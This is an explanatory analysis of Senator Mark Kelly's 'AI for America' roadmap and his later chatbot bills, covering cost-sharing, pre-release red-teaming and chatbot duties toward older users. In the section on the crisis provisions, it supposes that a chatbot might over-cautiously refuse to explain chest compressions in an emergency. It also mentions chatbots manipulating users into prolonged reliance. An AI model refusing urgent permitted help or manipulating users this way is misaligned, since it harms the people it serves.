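# Mark Kelly's "AI for America" roadmap on AI safety, public trust and accountability

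## What is the "AI for America" roadmap, and how much of it is about safety?

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, published *AI for America*, which he calls a roadmap, on 17 September 2025. Its proposals on artificial intelligence have no legal force, and the larger ones would need an act of Congress. The main proposal is a federal fund that big AI companies would pay into, to train workers and build the power and water systems that data centers need. Two pages near the end deal with safety and public trust.

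"AI for America" is mostly about accountability for costs, the idea that AI companies should pay for the strain that AI puts on workers, power and water. Other people who call for accountability mean that a developer or operator should be legally liable when its system injures someone.

### Why Kelly wrote it

Kelly flew 39 combat missions as a naval aviator, became a Navy test pilot, and then went to space four times on the shuttle. He now sits on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees. At a public talk in March 2026, he said he had always been "on the operator side, not the policy side" of technology, according to Brookings' transcript, *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026). As a senator, he first heard about AI in Armed Services hearings, where, before ChatGPT came out, witnesses described it as something in the future.

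The Senate responded with meetings. Kelly recalled one with about 20 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Everybody got about five minutes, "and then we went away. Nothing happened." He asked his staff whether legislation was coming. It did not look likely, so his office decided to write its own paper, and the staff first talked to utilities, universities and AI companies.

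His other reason was social media. Kelly told the Brookings audience that he did not want the country to look back in 20 years on a technology that nobody likes and nobody did anything about. He asks parents of young children whether they would rather have their kids smoke or use social media as teenagers, and he says about half choose cigarettes. That worry is about children's safety. But when he introduced the paper in 2025, jobs and infrastructure came first. ASU News' *Sen. Kelly, ASU President Crow discuss AI industry workforce training* (2025) covered a launch event at Arizona State University two days after publication. Kelly said he saw "a lot of risk", then named people left without a path to a good job and data centers straining the utilities.

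He made the same point at a conference in Washington on the day of publication. He called retraining workers the "biggest thing" for lawmakers to work on, Axios reported in *Mark Kelly* (2025), and said that without the right framework the United States would fall behind China. In the excerpts his office released afterwards, Senator Mark Kelly's *ICYMI* release, he mentions guardrails, meaning rules or technical limits that keep an AI system from causing harm, as something still to work out with industry, unions and universities. His example of success was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which he had helped negotiate and which was meant to boost American semiconductor manufacturing. The law is a model for industrial policy but offers little guidance on how to make a product safe.

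### The AI Horizon Fund

The fund is the center of the plan. Kelly writes that many people have published AI roadmaps but few explain who would pay for the ideas in them, and he presents the fund as his answer. *Kelly Releases AI for America*, the press release that accompanied the paper, makes the same case.

The AI Horizon Fund would be a federal trust fund with mandatory spending, so Congress would not have to vote on the money every year. Kelly also wants a governance structure that shields the fund from short-term political and business pressure, though he does not say who would govern it.

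It is less clear who would have to pay. In his formal recommendation, Kelly asks for a focus on the biggest "frontier" companies, which build the most capable AI systems. A few pages earlier, he writes of big companies "developing and deploying" AI, a much larger group. By the time of his Brookings talk, he was also including data center companies and companies that benefit from AI. Josh Rudolph of the German Marshall Fund, who was in the audience, asked him whether the charge should reach firms that only deploy AI, whether startups should be exempt, and what to do about foreign companies operating in the United States. Kelly said these were good questions and that his office was still talking with the AI companies about how to raise the money.

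Kelly floats three possible bases for the payments:

- large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land;
- profits from digital advertising tools that run on AI;
- revenue windfalls from AI.

He describes the list as a starting point. The paper gives no rate, threshold or target sum, so nobody could work out from it what a given company would owe. The three charges would fall on different businesses at different times. A charge on power and water would apply to anyone running large data centers from the first day, profitable or not. A charge on advertising profits would mostly affect companies that already have a big advertising business. A windfall charge would raise no money until there was a windfall to tax.

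That last problem already applied in 2025. Kelly justifies the fund by the "enormous profits" of the leading companies, but the news outlet Puck objected that few big technology firms, apart from chipmakers like Nvidia, were making any profit from AI. His office reprinted the objection in a press roundup, Senator Mark Kelly's *In the News*. Kelly still proposed legislation for the fund in September 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

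"AI for America" gives two slightly different descriptions of what the fund would pay for. In one passage, Kelly lists workers, infrastructure and "responsible deployment", but the box that sets out the fund's purposes lists only worker training and infrastructure. A bill based on the box alone would leave out safety. Later, in the chapter on trust, Kelly suggests that the fund could support government testing of AI products and research into responsible development.

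### Where the pages go

The paper runs to 19 numbered pages before the endnotes. After an executive summary and a contents page come five chapters.

| Chapter | Pages | Numbered recommendations | Endnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI Horizon Fund | 3–6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Workers | 7–12 | 6 | 4 |
| 3. Infrastructure | 13–16 | 8 | 8 |
| 4. Public trust | 17–18 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. What's next | 19 | 0 | 0 |

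The chapter on workers is the longest. Kelly wants to expand union apprenticeships and community college courses, make credentials portable between states, and have Congress require public job centers to teach AI skills. For people who lose their jobs, he proposes an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance. He concedes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a similar earlier program for workers hurt by foreign trade, too often failed them. He also wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track in near real time where AI is creating and destroying jobs.

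The chapter draws on a McKinsey Global Institute estimate of 12 million job transitions, or moves from one kind of work to another, by 2030, as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. At Brookings, Kelly instead spoke of estimates of 12 million unemployed people, a far worse outcome than the one in his paper. He added that nobody knows what will happen and that past productivity gains have tended to create jobs.

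The infrastructure chapter has the most recommendations. Kelly writes that data centers use about 4 percent of the nation's electricity and by some estimates could use up to 12 percent by 2030. Utilities normally spread the cost of new power plants and lines across all their customers, so a household can pay for capacity that only a data center needs. Kelly wants data center companies to pay that cost. He also asks for faster permitting, more geothermal and nuclear power, and cooling methods that use less water.

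Chapter 4, "Earning Public Trust in AI", touches on testing, chatbots and teenagers, fraud, and who is accountable for harm. It lists six open questions instead of the numbered recommendations found in the other chapters.

Outside the two-page trust chapter, Kelly adds only a few sentences about safety. The worker chapter calls for guardrails against intrusive surveillance and abusive automated management on the job. The infrastructure chapter warns that data centers are becoming targets for cyberattacks and recommends better security for them, but this is meant to protect the facilities, not to protect people from AI. The numbered recommendation headed "Transparency, Standards, And Reporting" covers reporting on energy, water, emissions and construction timelines. In total, safety takes up roughly a tenth of the paper, and none of its 16 numbered recommendations is about how AI models behave.

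### The political setting

Two years earlier, a Democratic president had put these priorities in a different order. On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles is that AI must be "safe and secure", and it calls for standardized evaluations and for ways to find and reduce risks before a system is put to use. Support for American workers comes third. The order also defines AI red-teaming, a term Kelly also uses, as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, usually by a team that attacks it as an adversary would.

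Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It was one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In July he released his own AI Action Plan. The administration's web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" and names three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three executive orders came with the plan. According to Tech Policy Press, they targeted what the administration regards as ideological bias in AI systems, promoted exports of American AI, and sped up data center construction.

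Kelly published his paper two months later, when his party controlled neither Congress nor the White House. Like Trump, he wants America to stay ahead of China and wants data centers built. He disagrees with the administration about who should pay and whether the industry needs rules. In January 2026, Axios's *Sen. Mark Kelly* placed him in a faction of Democrats who do not want to be the anti-AI party but think Republicans have gone too far toward a market with no rules. "We want AI to be successful," he told the outlet. Trump had by then issued an order against state AI laws, and Kelly complained that the president was blocking the states without offering any national rules in their place.

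### What supporters and critics saw in it

Nearly two dozen public figures endorsed the plan, according to *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents 'AI for America' roadmap*, a Center Square story published in the Washington Examiner. Julie Su, a former acting labor secretary, liked that the plan would require those who profit from AI to ensure that workers share in the gains. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, said Kelly was taking on problems that companies and markets cannot solve alone, such as young people's preparation for work, retraining, and the demand for electricity. On its event page, *American Leadership in AI, Science, and Innovation*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that hosted Kelly for a talk, praised the "commonsense principle" that big technology companies should contribute.

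The reactions that Kelly's office collected from social media are similar. Barack Obama wrote that the country needs more ideas like these. The Teamsters union welcomed a senator who thinks organized labor should have a say. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, praised the sharing of costs. Only two of the comments lean toward safety. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said the current direction of AI needs more oversight and called the paper "a good starting point". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, wrote that astronauts do not get to "move fast and break things" and that Kelly was charting a safer course. Kelly's office chose which comments to reprint, so the praise proves little, but it is more telling that even supporters said so little about safety.

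The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, noticed the same thing and rather welcomed it. Its commentary *Democrats pivot on AI* contrasts Kelly's paper with Biden's order and with other Democratic proposals for strong rules on how companies build and release AI models. It reads Kelly as having moved from regulating models to redistributing profits, in a paper that covers safety but gives it "much less attention". The foundation suggests that Democrats may have concluded that taxing the industry is easier than restricting it, because Colorado's legislature had just delayed that state's AI law and a federal judge had blocked a California law on election deepfakes. Reason still has doubts about the fund, which it regards as a tax on one industry. It argues that utilities lack flexible markets more than capital, and that federal money could make this worse.

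The page count supports the foundation's point about emphasis. The idea of a party-wide pivot is weaker, since it rests on one senator's paper, and the commentary concedes that details are scant and that Democratic priorities could change again. Kelly's account of his motives does not mention Colorado or California. He also does not seem to regard the fund as a substitute for regulation, since he hopes the paper will be the starting point for AI regulation in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026).

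Kelly partly replies to this in the paper's opening pages, where he writes that his ideas "don't cover every aspect of AI and our society". That is reasonable for a short paper about who should pay, but it does not explain why grid financing got a numbered recommendation and the testing of AI models did not. Reason's summary, however, misses Kelly's suggestion in the trust chapter that outside experts could be required to red-team AI products before release. Such a legal requirement would be regulation of models in the ordinary sense.

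## What does the roadmap say about testing, transparency, children and accountability?

In the trust chapter, Senator Mark Kelly makes a business case for safety. He argues that people have begun to see AI do harm, and that if this continues, they will stop trusting it and fewer will use it. Developers who want customers should therefore make safety "a foundation of AI development, not an afterthought".

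Kelly reasons the same way about data centers, where the people to win over are the neighbors. A data center that strains a town's water supply can "spark backlash that threatens future growth". On the last page he describes a cycle in which responsible deployment builds trust and trust brings in more users. This argument lets a senator who wants the industry to succeed ask for safety without sounding like its opponent. It also depends on the factual claim that distrust keeps people from using AI.

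### The evidence for the trust argument

Kelly writes that only 41 percent of Americans are willing to trust AI. The number is correct and comes from KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reports the American results of a global survey that University of Melbourne researchers ran with the accounting firm. Kelly could have argued for rules more directly by citing the survey's findings that 72 percent of Americans believe AI regulation is required and only 29 percent think current safeguards are sufficient.

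The survey cannot show that the harms Kelly mentions lowered trust. The researchers questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), and the news stories Kelly cites about chatbots and teenagers came out the following August. IT-Online reported that people had become less trusting since an earlier survey, which the researchers conducted in 17 countries before ChatGPT came out in 2022. That decline supports Kelly's case better, but its cause is unknown. The problem Americans reported most often was inaccuracy, which 55 percent had experienced, and Kelly's chapter has nothing about wrong answers beyond the word "reliability" near the end.

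The argument that more trust would lead to more adoption is weaker. Worldwide, 66 percent of people already used AI with some regularity, though only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In the American workplace results, 58 percent said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Many people evidently use AI even though they say they do not trust it. Kelly could answer that they would use it more if they trusted it, or that someone who lets a chatbot draft an email may still not give it access to a bank account. Both are plausible, but the survey does not show whether either is true.

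Kelly cites two reports from August 2025 on the risk to teenagers. One is a New York Times article headlined "A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In." The other, from Reuters, is about Meta's internal rules, which according to the headline let bots hold "sensual" chats with children and give false medical information. Outside testers are useful for finding behavior that a company has missed. But when a company's own rules permit the behavior, requiring it to publish those rules would expose the behavior more directly, and Kelly does not propose such a requirement.

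Kelly's source on fraud is a public warning from December 2024, the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024). It describes how criminals clone a relative's voice to ask for emergency money, forge identity documents, and appear on live video as a company executive. It gives no case counts or loss figures, so it supports his claim that such fraud happens but not claims about its scale. As a rough indication of scale, the FBI received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints in the first seven months of 2025, according to Deltaplex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI* (2025).

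The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word, and anyone who gets a suspicious call to hang up and call the organization back. Kelly wants developers to take on more of the job of protecting people, but testing has limits here because several of the methods on the FBI's list are ordinary uses of AI, such as translating a message or making a profile picture. A tester can establish that a model translates fluently, but not which customer will use the translations to steal from someone. Monitoring after release probably matters more for that kind of harm.

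### How firm are the proposals?

Kelly commits himself to some of these ideas much more than to others.

| Subject | What Kelly writes | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | New models "must be rigorously tested" | Who tests, which models, and what follows a bad result |
| Outside red-teaming | Requiring it is "one approach" | Whether he prefers it to other approaches |
| Monitoring after release | "We need" it | Who monitors, and who receives the findings |
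| Standards and regulations | They should be "consistent" | What they would require, and who would write them |
| Transparency about AI systems | Partnerships that enhance it are "critical" | What a developer would have to disclose |
| Children, crime, elections, the military, liability, major incidents | Open questions | The answers |

Testing before release is the strongest of these, but the sentence proposing it does not specify who must do the testing. A company could read it as an instruction to test its own products and decide for itself whether they pass. The next sentence offers a stricter version, in which the law would require red-teaming of AI products by "trusted entities". CyberScoop's *Investing in safe, secure AI is key to U.S. dominance*, a news story about a later Kelly speech, summarizes the plan as calling for evaluations by third parties and government agencies, which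 makes it sound more settled than it is.

The stated purpose of the testing is also narrow. Kelly wants it to "identify potential misuse", which normally means what a bad actor could do with a model. That covers the scammer with a cloned voice, but it does not obviously cover a teenager who is harmed while using a chatbot as its maker intended, which is the first danger the chapter mentions. Perhaps Kelly meant both, since he was writing a policy paper and not a statute, but a bill would have to make that explicit.

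Kelly suggests that national laboratories, public safety agencies and other institutions with long experience of "sensitive missions" do the testing. They seem well suited to questions about weapons or attacks on infrastructure. It is less clear that they know much about how lonely teenagers respond to chatbots, and he names no child psychologists or consumer protection agencies.

The AI Horizon Fund could finance the agencies, although testing is not among its listed purposes. AI companies would then be paying for the inspection of their own products. Kelly wants to insulate the fund from business pressure, and that protection would matter more for testing than for apprenticeships, because a company has much more to gain from a lenient safety test than from a bad training course.

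The chapter leaves out most of the details a law would need. Kelly names no agency to run the testing system and sets no threshold for which models it covers, so "new models" could mean anything from a frontier system to a student's project. He also proposes no penalty for companies that skip the tests and gives no one the power to delay a release when the results are bad.

### The six open questions

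The last part of the chapter is a box of questions that Kelly wants experts, companies, government and the public to answer together. In his order, and shortened, they are:

- How should AI be used on the battlefield?
- How can the country protect children from age-inappropriate or dangerous technology?
- How can it keep criminals from using AI?
- How can it prevent misuse in elections and damage to democracy?
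- Who is accountable when AI leads to real-life harm, and how is that ensured?
- How should governments guard against and respond to major AI incidents and emerging threats?

This list covers most of what people usually mean by AI safety, which shows that Kelly had thought about the range of the subject. But he takes no position on any of the six items. On children, for instance, he does not say whether companies should check users' ages, whether parents should have controls, or whether some products should be off limits to minors. His later chatbot bill addresses part of that question.

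Kelly could have gone further on some of these issues without much political risk. In KPMG's survey, 85 percent of Americans wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation, and 52 percent worried that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. Kelly writes at the end of the paper that nobody has all the answers and that this is no excuse for doing nothing. That is a fair attitude to battlefield AI, where the questions are hard, but a weaker reason for saying nothing specific about children, since the chapter opens with evidence that chatbots may be harming them.

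### Accountability for costs and for harm

"Accountability" has two meanings in the paper, and Kelly has developed only one of them, accountability for costs. He argues that a company should bear the loss even on a power plant that its data center never ends up using. In September 2026 he turned the idea of a fund into the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he announced in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

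One of the six questions is about accountability for harm, which is hard to assign because several parties may have contributed to an injury. With a companion chatbot, the company that trained the model may also run the service, so there is an obvious defendant. A scammer who uses a voice cloner is already breaking the law, and the dispute is over whether the toolmaker should have done more to stop him. When an employer's software unfairly marks down a worker, the employer may blame the vendor, and the vendor may blame the developer of the underlying model. A liability rule would have to set how much care each party owes and who has to prove what, and Kelly does not start on either task.

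Kelly's proposed fund would not hold companies accountable for injuries their chatbots cause. Under any of the three bases he suggests for payments, a company would owe the same amount whether its chatbot was safe or had injured children, so the payments would give it no particular reason to make the chatbot safer. The money would also not go to the families of injured children, since Kelly wants it spent on purposes such as training and infrastructure.

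### Workers and data centers

The most specific safety proposal outside the trust chapter concerns the workplace. Kelly wants the United States to lead in setting "clear guidance and guardrails" against intrusive surveillance and "abusive automated management", such as software that sets a worker's pace or disciplines workers without a manager's judgment. He says these rules would reduce "employee distrust and uncertainty". He also wants employers to talk to workers and unions about when they use AI and how they collect data, and he calls union bargaining power essential for workers to benefit.

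Kelly does not define "intrusive" or "abusive". In a 2026 letter to the Trump administration, he and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, were more specific about the guardrails. According to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, they asked that workers know how their employer uses AI, what data it collects and how it makes decisions. They also asked that human judgment stay central and that workers have recourse when an automated system affects their assignments, evaluations or jobs. The AFL-CIO, the union federation whose principles they endorsed, welcomed the letter.

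The letter covers much that the paper left out, but it is a request that the administration does not have to grant. The two lawmakers asked for the guardrails in federal policy, guidance and procurement. Procurement may be the most practical of these because the government can set conditions for the software it buys without passing a law for every employer.

Kelly is much clearer about transparency for data centers than for AI models. He justifies his recommendation on environmental reporting by arguing that fragmented data makes planning nearly impossible.

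"AI for America" would let a town find out how much water a data center uses, but not whether a chatbot running there had failed a safety test. A similar recommendation for models could have developers report their test results and serious incidents in a common format. Without this, nobody outside the companies can compare one system with another.

### The speech at the Center for American Progress

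Kelly used firmer language than in the September paper when he spoke at the Center for American Progress in late 2025. The think tank lists the event in its review of that year's talks, *CAP's Path Forward Series* (2025), and CyberScoop reported that it came after the paper. He called for "clear enforceable standards" to make sure AI respects civil rights and protects privacy, along with "strong transparency requirements, accountability mechanisms and international coordination". The paper had treated transparency as something for partnerships to enhance, whereas the speech called for requirements, though Kelly still did not say what companies would have to disclose or who would enforce it.

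In the speech, Kelly gave a second commercial reason for safety, arguing that strong safeguards could set American AI apart from that of competitors such as China and Russia. Asked how the United States would get other countries to accept its standards when companies have to operate under many different laws, he said it should move first. If America writes the rules, he said, "maybe we can get our allies to work within the system". He thought the country would have leverage, and added, "I hope we do."

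For this to work, foreign buyers must value safety enough to choose a safer product even when a rival is cheaper or more capable. Kelly offered no evidence that they do. He also warned that so much money depends on AI that a burst bubble "might make the downturn in 2008 look like a party". That risk is a reason to want AI to be trustworthy, but also a reason to hesitate before delaying a valuable product over a bad test result, and he did not say which should take priority.

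### Where the trust argument falls short

The argument works best when the people harmed are customers and know they were harmed. Parents who read about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager can delete the app, and losing users gives the company a financial reason to fix the problem, even without a new law.

Kelly does not discuss the cases where this fails, two of which appear in his own paper. In a voice-cloning scam, the AI tool's customer is the criminal, not the victim, and the tool does what the criminal wants. With automated management, the customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with software that treats workers badly. Other harms stay hidden, as when a job applicant rejected by a biased system never learns that a system was involved.

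If one careless company makes people wary of chatbots in general, its careful competitors lose business too, and the careless company bears only part of the damage it caused. Kelly writes of "earning" trust, but a company can also protect its reputation by hiding problems, and an executive who cares only about adoption might settle for appearing safe.

Testing before release avoids much of this problem because it does not depend on customers noticing anything. A red team can check whether a model will help with fraud before there are any victims, and whether a hiring tool treats similar applicants differently, which no single applicant could see. But a company that tests only to keep its customers has little reason to look for harms to other people, so it matters whether outside testing is a legal duty or just "one approach".

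By May 2026 Kelly had a better argument for testing, drawn from his time in the Navy and at NASA. "You test. You plan. You ask hard questions," he wrote in a piece excerpted in his *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*. Engineers test a spacecraft because it might fail with people on board, regardless of public opinion. He added that a voluntary process for checking models before release did not go "nearly far enough".

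## Which of these promises has Kelly turned into bills?

Kelly has turned two parts of the roadmap, protection for people who use chatbots and the fund for workers, into substantial bills of his own. He has instead backed another senator's bill on children.

### What the Senior Chatbot Protection Act requires

On 23 July 2026, Kelly and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced S. 5117, the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a 27-page bill on AI chatbots.

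The bill covers software that accepts open-ended questions and gives answers its maker did not fully script, whether the user types, speaks to a device or talks to an avatar. It exempts tools that give only set or contextual replies and are limited to a narrow subject. Its duties apply to anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the United States, regardless of size, so a two-person startup would have the same duties as OpenAI.

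A chatbot would have to disclose that it is a machine at the start of each conversation, and again at "reasonably regular intervals" in a long one. It could not pose as a human or a licensed professional. It would also have to disclose whether and when people oversee or review the conversation. At a Senate hearing a week later, Kelly described phoning his cable company and suspecting that the voice was artificial, until he questioned it and a real person seemed to take over (Senator Mark Kelly, *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*). The bill might not have covered that call, because a customer service bot that can discuss only cable accounts could fall under the exemption for narrow tools.

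The stricter duties apply when a user wants personal guidance on a high-stakes decision, meaning one about health care, estate planning, guardianship or money that could have significant or irreversible consequences. Companies would need "reasonable and appropriate methods" for detecting these requests. The chatbot would then have to warn the user that it is not a licensed professional, that its answer should not be the only basis for the decision, and that no legal privilege protects the conversation. A general question about how annuities work would not trigger the warnings.

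A crisis means suicidal thoughts, an intent to harm others, an imminent threat to someone's safety or a medical emergency. The chatbot would have to refer the user to emergency services, a human professional or a crisis line such as 988. It could not give advice on self-harm, on changing medication, or on managing a medical emergency "without professional assistance". The rule on medical emergencies needs work, because a cautious company might program its chatbot to refuse to explain chest compressions to someone whose husband has stopped breathing and who is waiting for an ambulance.

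Companies would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent designs that:

- encourage excessive reliance or prolonged use;
- exploit memory loss, isolation or other age-related limitations;
- discourage users from seeking help from family, caregivers or professionals;
- encourage users to put the chatbot ahead of real relationships;
- keep urging users to continue after they try to leave;
- use guilt, distress or fear to keep them talking.

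A "reasonable steps" requirement is weaker than a ban, and the bill explicitly allows chatbots that reduce loneliness or offer "benign companionship". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have to decide when companionship becomes excessive reliance.

Companies would report "material adverse incidents" to the FTC and the National Institutes of Health each year. The reports would cover how many incidents involved a high-stakes decision or a crisis, whether the chatbot referred users in crisis to help, how the company detects crises and what it has corrected. The agencies would publish aggregate figures. These requirements go well beyond the roadmap, but the FTC would decide what counts as an incident, and aggregate figures may not let the public compare one company's chatbot with another's.

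The bill doesn't require a company to test a chatbot before release or to let outsiders test it. A company could hardly build a working crisis detector without testing it, but it would do that testing itself.

Companies could also have to comply with parts of the law for about six months before they have the official instructions. Most duties start 180 days after the bill becomes law, but the FTC has a full year to write the rules on how disclosures should look and how often they should appear. The crisis duties start after one year, and crisis detection has to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. NIST has 18 months to write that guidance.

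### A worked example

The text of Senator Mark Kelly's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* lists the investment of retirement assets among its serious situations, such as when a 70-year-old asks a chatbot whether to move $200,000 of retirement savings from a bond fund into an annuity. The bill's one-page summary leaves financial decisions out of that list.

The chatbot has already disclosed that it is a machine. It must recognize the question as a high-stakes decision, give the three warnings and suggest checking with a trusted person or a licensed professional. If the user wants to talk to a daughter first, the chatbot must not discourage that. It may then answer the question, because the bill does not forbid financial advice. The bill also sets no standard for the quality of that advice.

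The company may keep the conversation only as needed to run the service, obey the law, prepare its incident reports, or guard against fraud, abuse and imminent harm. It may save the conversation so that the user can return to it, but it must offer a way to delete it. It may not pass the conversation to an annuity seller for marketing, even with the user's consent. Under the bill, users can consent to wider use of ordinary conversations, but not of those about high-stakes decisions or crises. Kelly's summary suggests that clear consent would be enough, so the bill is stricter than his description of it.

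The bill is less clear about whether companies could train AI models on the conversation. They could train on user information only with "affirmative consent", which means a separate request in plain language, with refusing at least as easy as agreeing. The limits on serious conversations seem to rule out training on this one altogether. But a company might argue that it needs real examples to build the detectors the bill requires, and the bill allows uses necessary to comply with it.

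If the chatbot gave no warning and this was the company's first violation, the FTC would have to notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem. If the company did so and certified in writing that the violation would not recur, the FTC could not seek civil penalties. The company would lose this chance if it had intentionally deceived people or created a substantial risk of imminent harm, or if the violation was repeated or ongoing. A faulty detector fails with one user after another, so the FTC could probably call many first violations "ongoing."

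If the company knew that its detector was broken and left it running, it could owe up to $50,000 for each violation, on top of other penalties in law. The bill does not specify how to count violations. Take a detector that failed in 1,000 conversations:

- if a court counts each conversation, the maximum is 1,000 × $50,000, or $50 million;
- if a court counts one broken detector, the maximum is $50,000.

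The smaller sum would have little effect on a large company. This penalty applies only to knowing or reckless violations, not honest mistakes.

A penalty would not by itself repay a user who lost money. State attorneys general could sue for damages or restitution on behalf of residents, and they would not have to wait, because the 60-day rule binds only the FTC. They could not bring a case under the bill while the FTC was suing the same company over the same violation. Users would get no new right to sue, though they would keep any claims under other laws. The bill partly resolves the roadmap's open question about who is accountable when AI causes harm. It puts the duty on whoever offers the chatbot, but leaves open what a separate developer of the underlying model owes.

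### Who would benefit

Despite the bill's title, most of its duties would protect users of every age. For example, suicidal users would be referred to a crisis line whatever their age. The bill defines an older adult as someone aged 65 or over, but the definition matters mainly for NIST's guidance, the accessibility of disclosures and the FTC's power to add new kinds of high-stakes decision.

But the bill has no age checks and no rules specific to minors. Companies would not have to collect or verify anyone's age for their reports, and the youngest age group in those reports is "younger than 50", which groups teenagers with people in their forties. The crisis rules address the roadmap's example of a suicidal teenager, but not Meta's internal rules on "sensual" chats with children.

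Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act* supports the bill with FBI figures for 2025, when Americans over 60 filed more than 201,000 complaints about internet crime and reported over $7.7 billion in losses. Those figures cover all kinds of internet crime, and a criminal who runs a fake chatbot will not obey a disclosure rule. It also cites a case that fits the bill better, in which a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man from New Jersey died while traveling to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real woman. A disclosure might have stopped him, but his impairment could also have kept him from understanding it, so the rule against exploiting cognitive limitations may matter more in cases like his.

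Outside reactions have been favorable and brief. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, a witness at the hearing, called the bill "absolutely a positive step forward" and said that people should, as a baseline, know whether they are talking to a person. He also stressed that chatbots are products and that companies choose how to build them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, welcomed the bill's attention to privacy and aging without assessing particular provisions. Neither group addressed the cost to small companies or the uncertainty over penalties.

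The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate record of its introduction. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, has argued for "light-touch" AI regulation and has his own chatbot bill.

Kelly has also started to gather evidence about older users. In June 2026, he and the Aging Committee's chairman, Republican Rick Scott of Florida, introduced the Aging with AI Act, which would support research into how older people use AI and its risks and benefits for them. Before the July hearing, Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to companies including OpenAI, Meta and X to ask how they make their products safe for older adults, whether they design with older adults in mind, and whether they know how many older people use the products. The letter does not compel the companies to answer, but their answers would help in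 judging the chatbot bill.

### Children and the chatbot bills

Kelly has compared social media to smoking when talking to parents, but his own chatbot bill is about older people. His record on children rests mostly on the GUARD Act, a bill led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) lists Kelly among the six senators who introduced it on 28 October 2025. A December release, Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), lists him among the senators who joined later, but the printed bill is the better source.

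The roadmap asked how to protect children but took no position. Six weeks later, Kelly signed on to a strict bill, the GUARD Act. As introduced, it would require every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age with a government ID or another reliable method, not just by typing in a birth date. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the owners proved their age, and keep minors from using "AI companions", chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The bill would also create criminal fines of up to $100,000 per offense for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that risk drawing minors into sexual conduct, or that encourage suicide or violence.

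| | Senior Chatbot Protection Act | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's role | Lead sponsor | Cosponsor | Not an original sponsor |
| Main approach | Warnings, crisis referrals, limits on data use | Age checks, ban on AI companions for minors | Family accounts, parental consent for teenagers |
| Latest recorded step | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, July 2026 | Approved by Senate Judiciary Committee, April 2026 | Approved by Senate Commerce Committee |

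The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill has drawn more criticism than Kelly's. NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, said the bill's age checks violate constitutional rights, according to Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill*. The outlet noted that courts have been receptive to some state laws that restrict access by age, including a Texas law on pornography sites that the Supreme Court upheld. Civil liberties and privacy groups object to language they consider too broad, The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports.

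Kelly's chatbot bill, the Senior Chatbot Protection Act, avoids the privacy dispute over age checks because it would not have companies ask users how old they are. The GUARD Act would require even elderly users to prove their age before asking a chatbot a harmless question. But the two bills define a chatbot in nearly the same way, so Kelly's could draw the same complaints that it is too broad.

The CHATBOT Act is the bill by Cruz and Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz. It would let parents oversee their children's accounts and require the most protective settings by default, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The bill's text lists John Curtis and Adam Schiff as the other sponsors (U.S. Senate, 2026). A tracker run by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, still listed three cosponsors in July 2026, the number Cruz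 started with, so Kelly had apparently not joined by then, though that doesn't necessarily mean he opposes the bill.

### State laws

Kelly's bills are also the best evidence of his position on pre-emption, or whether a federal AI law should override state laws. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would preserve any state law that is "at least as protective of users", and the GUARD Act has almost the same clause. Both would set a national minimum and let states go further. This fits his complaint in January 2026 that Trump was blocking the states without offering national rules.

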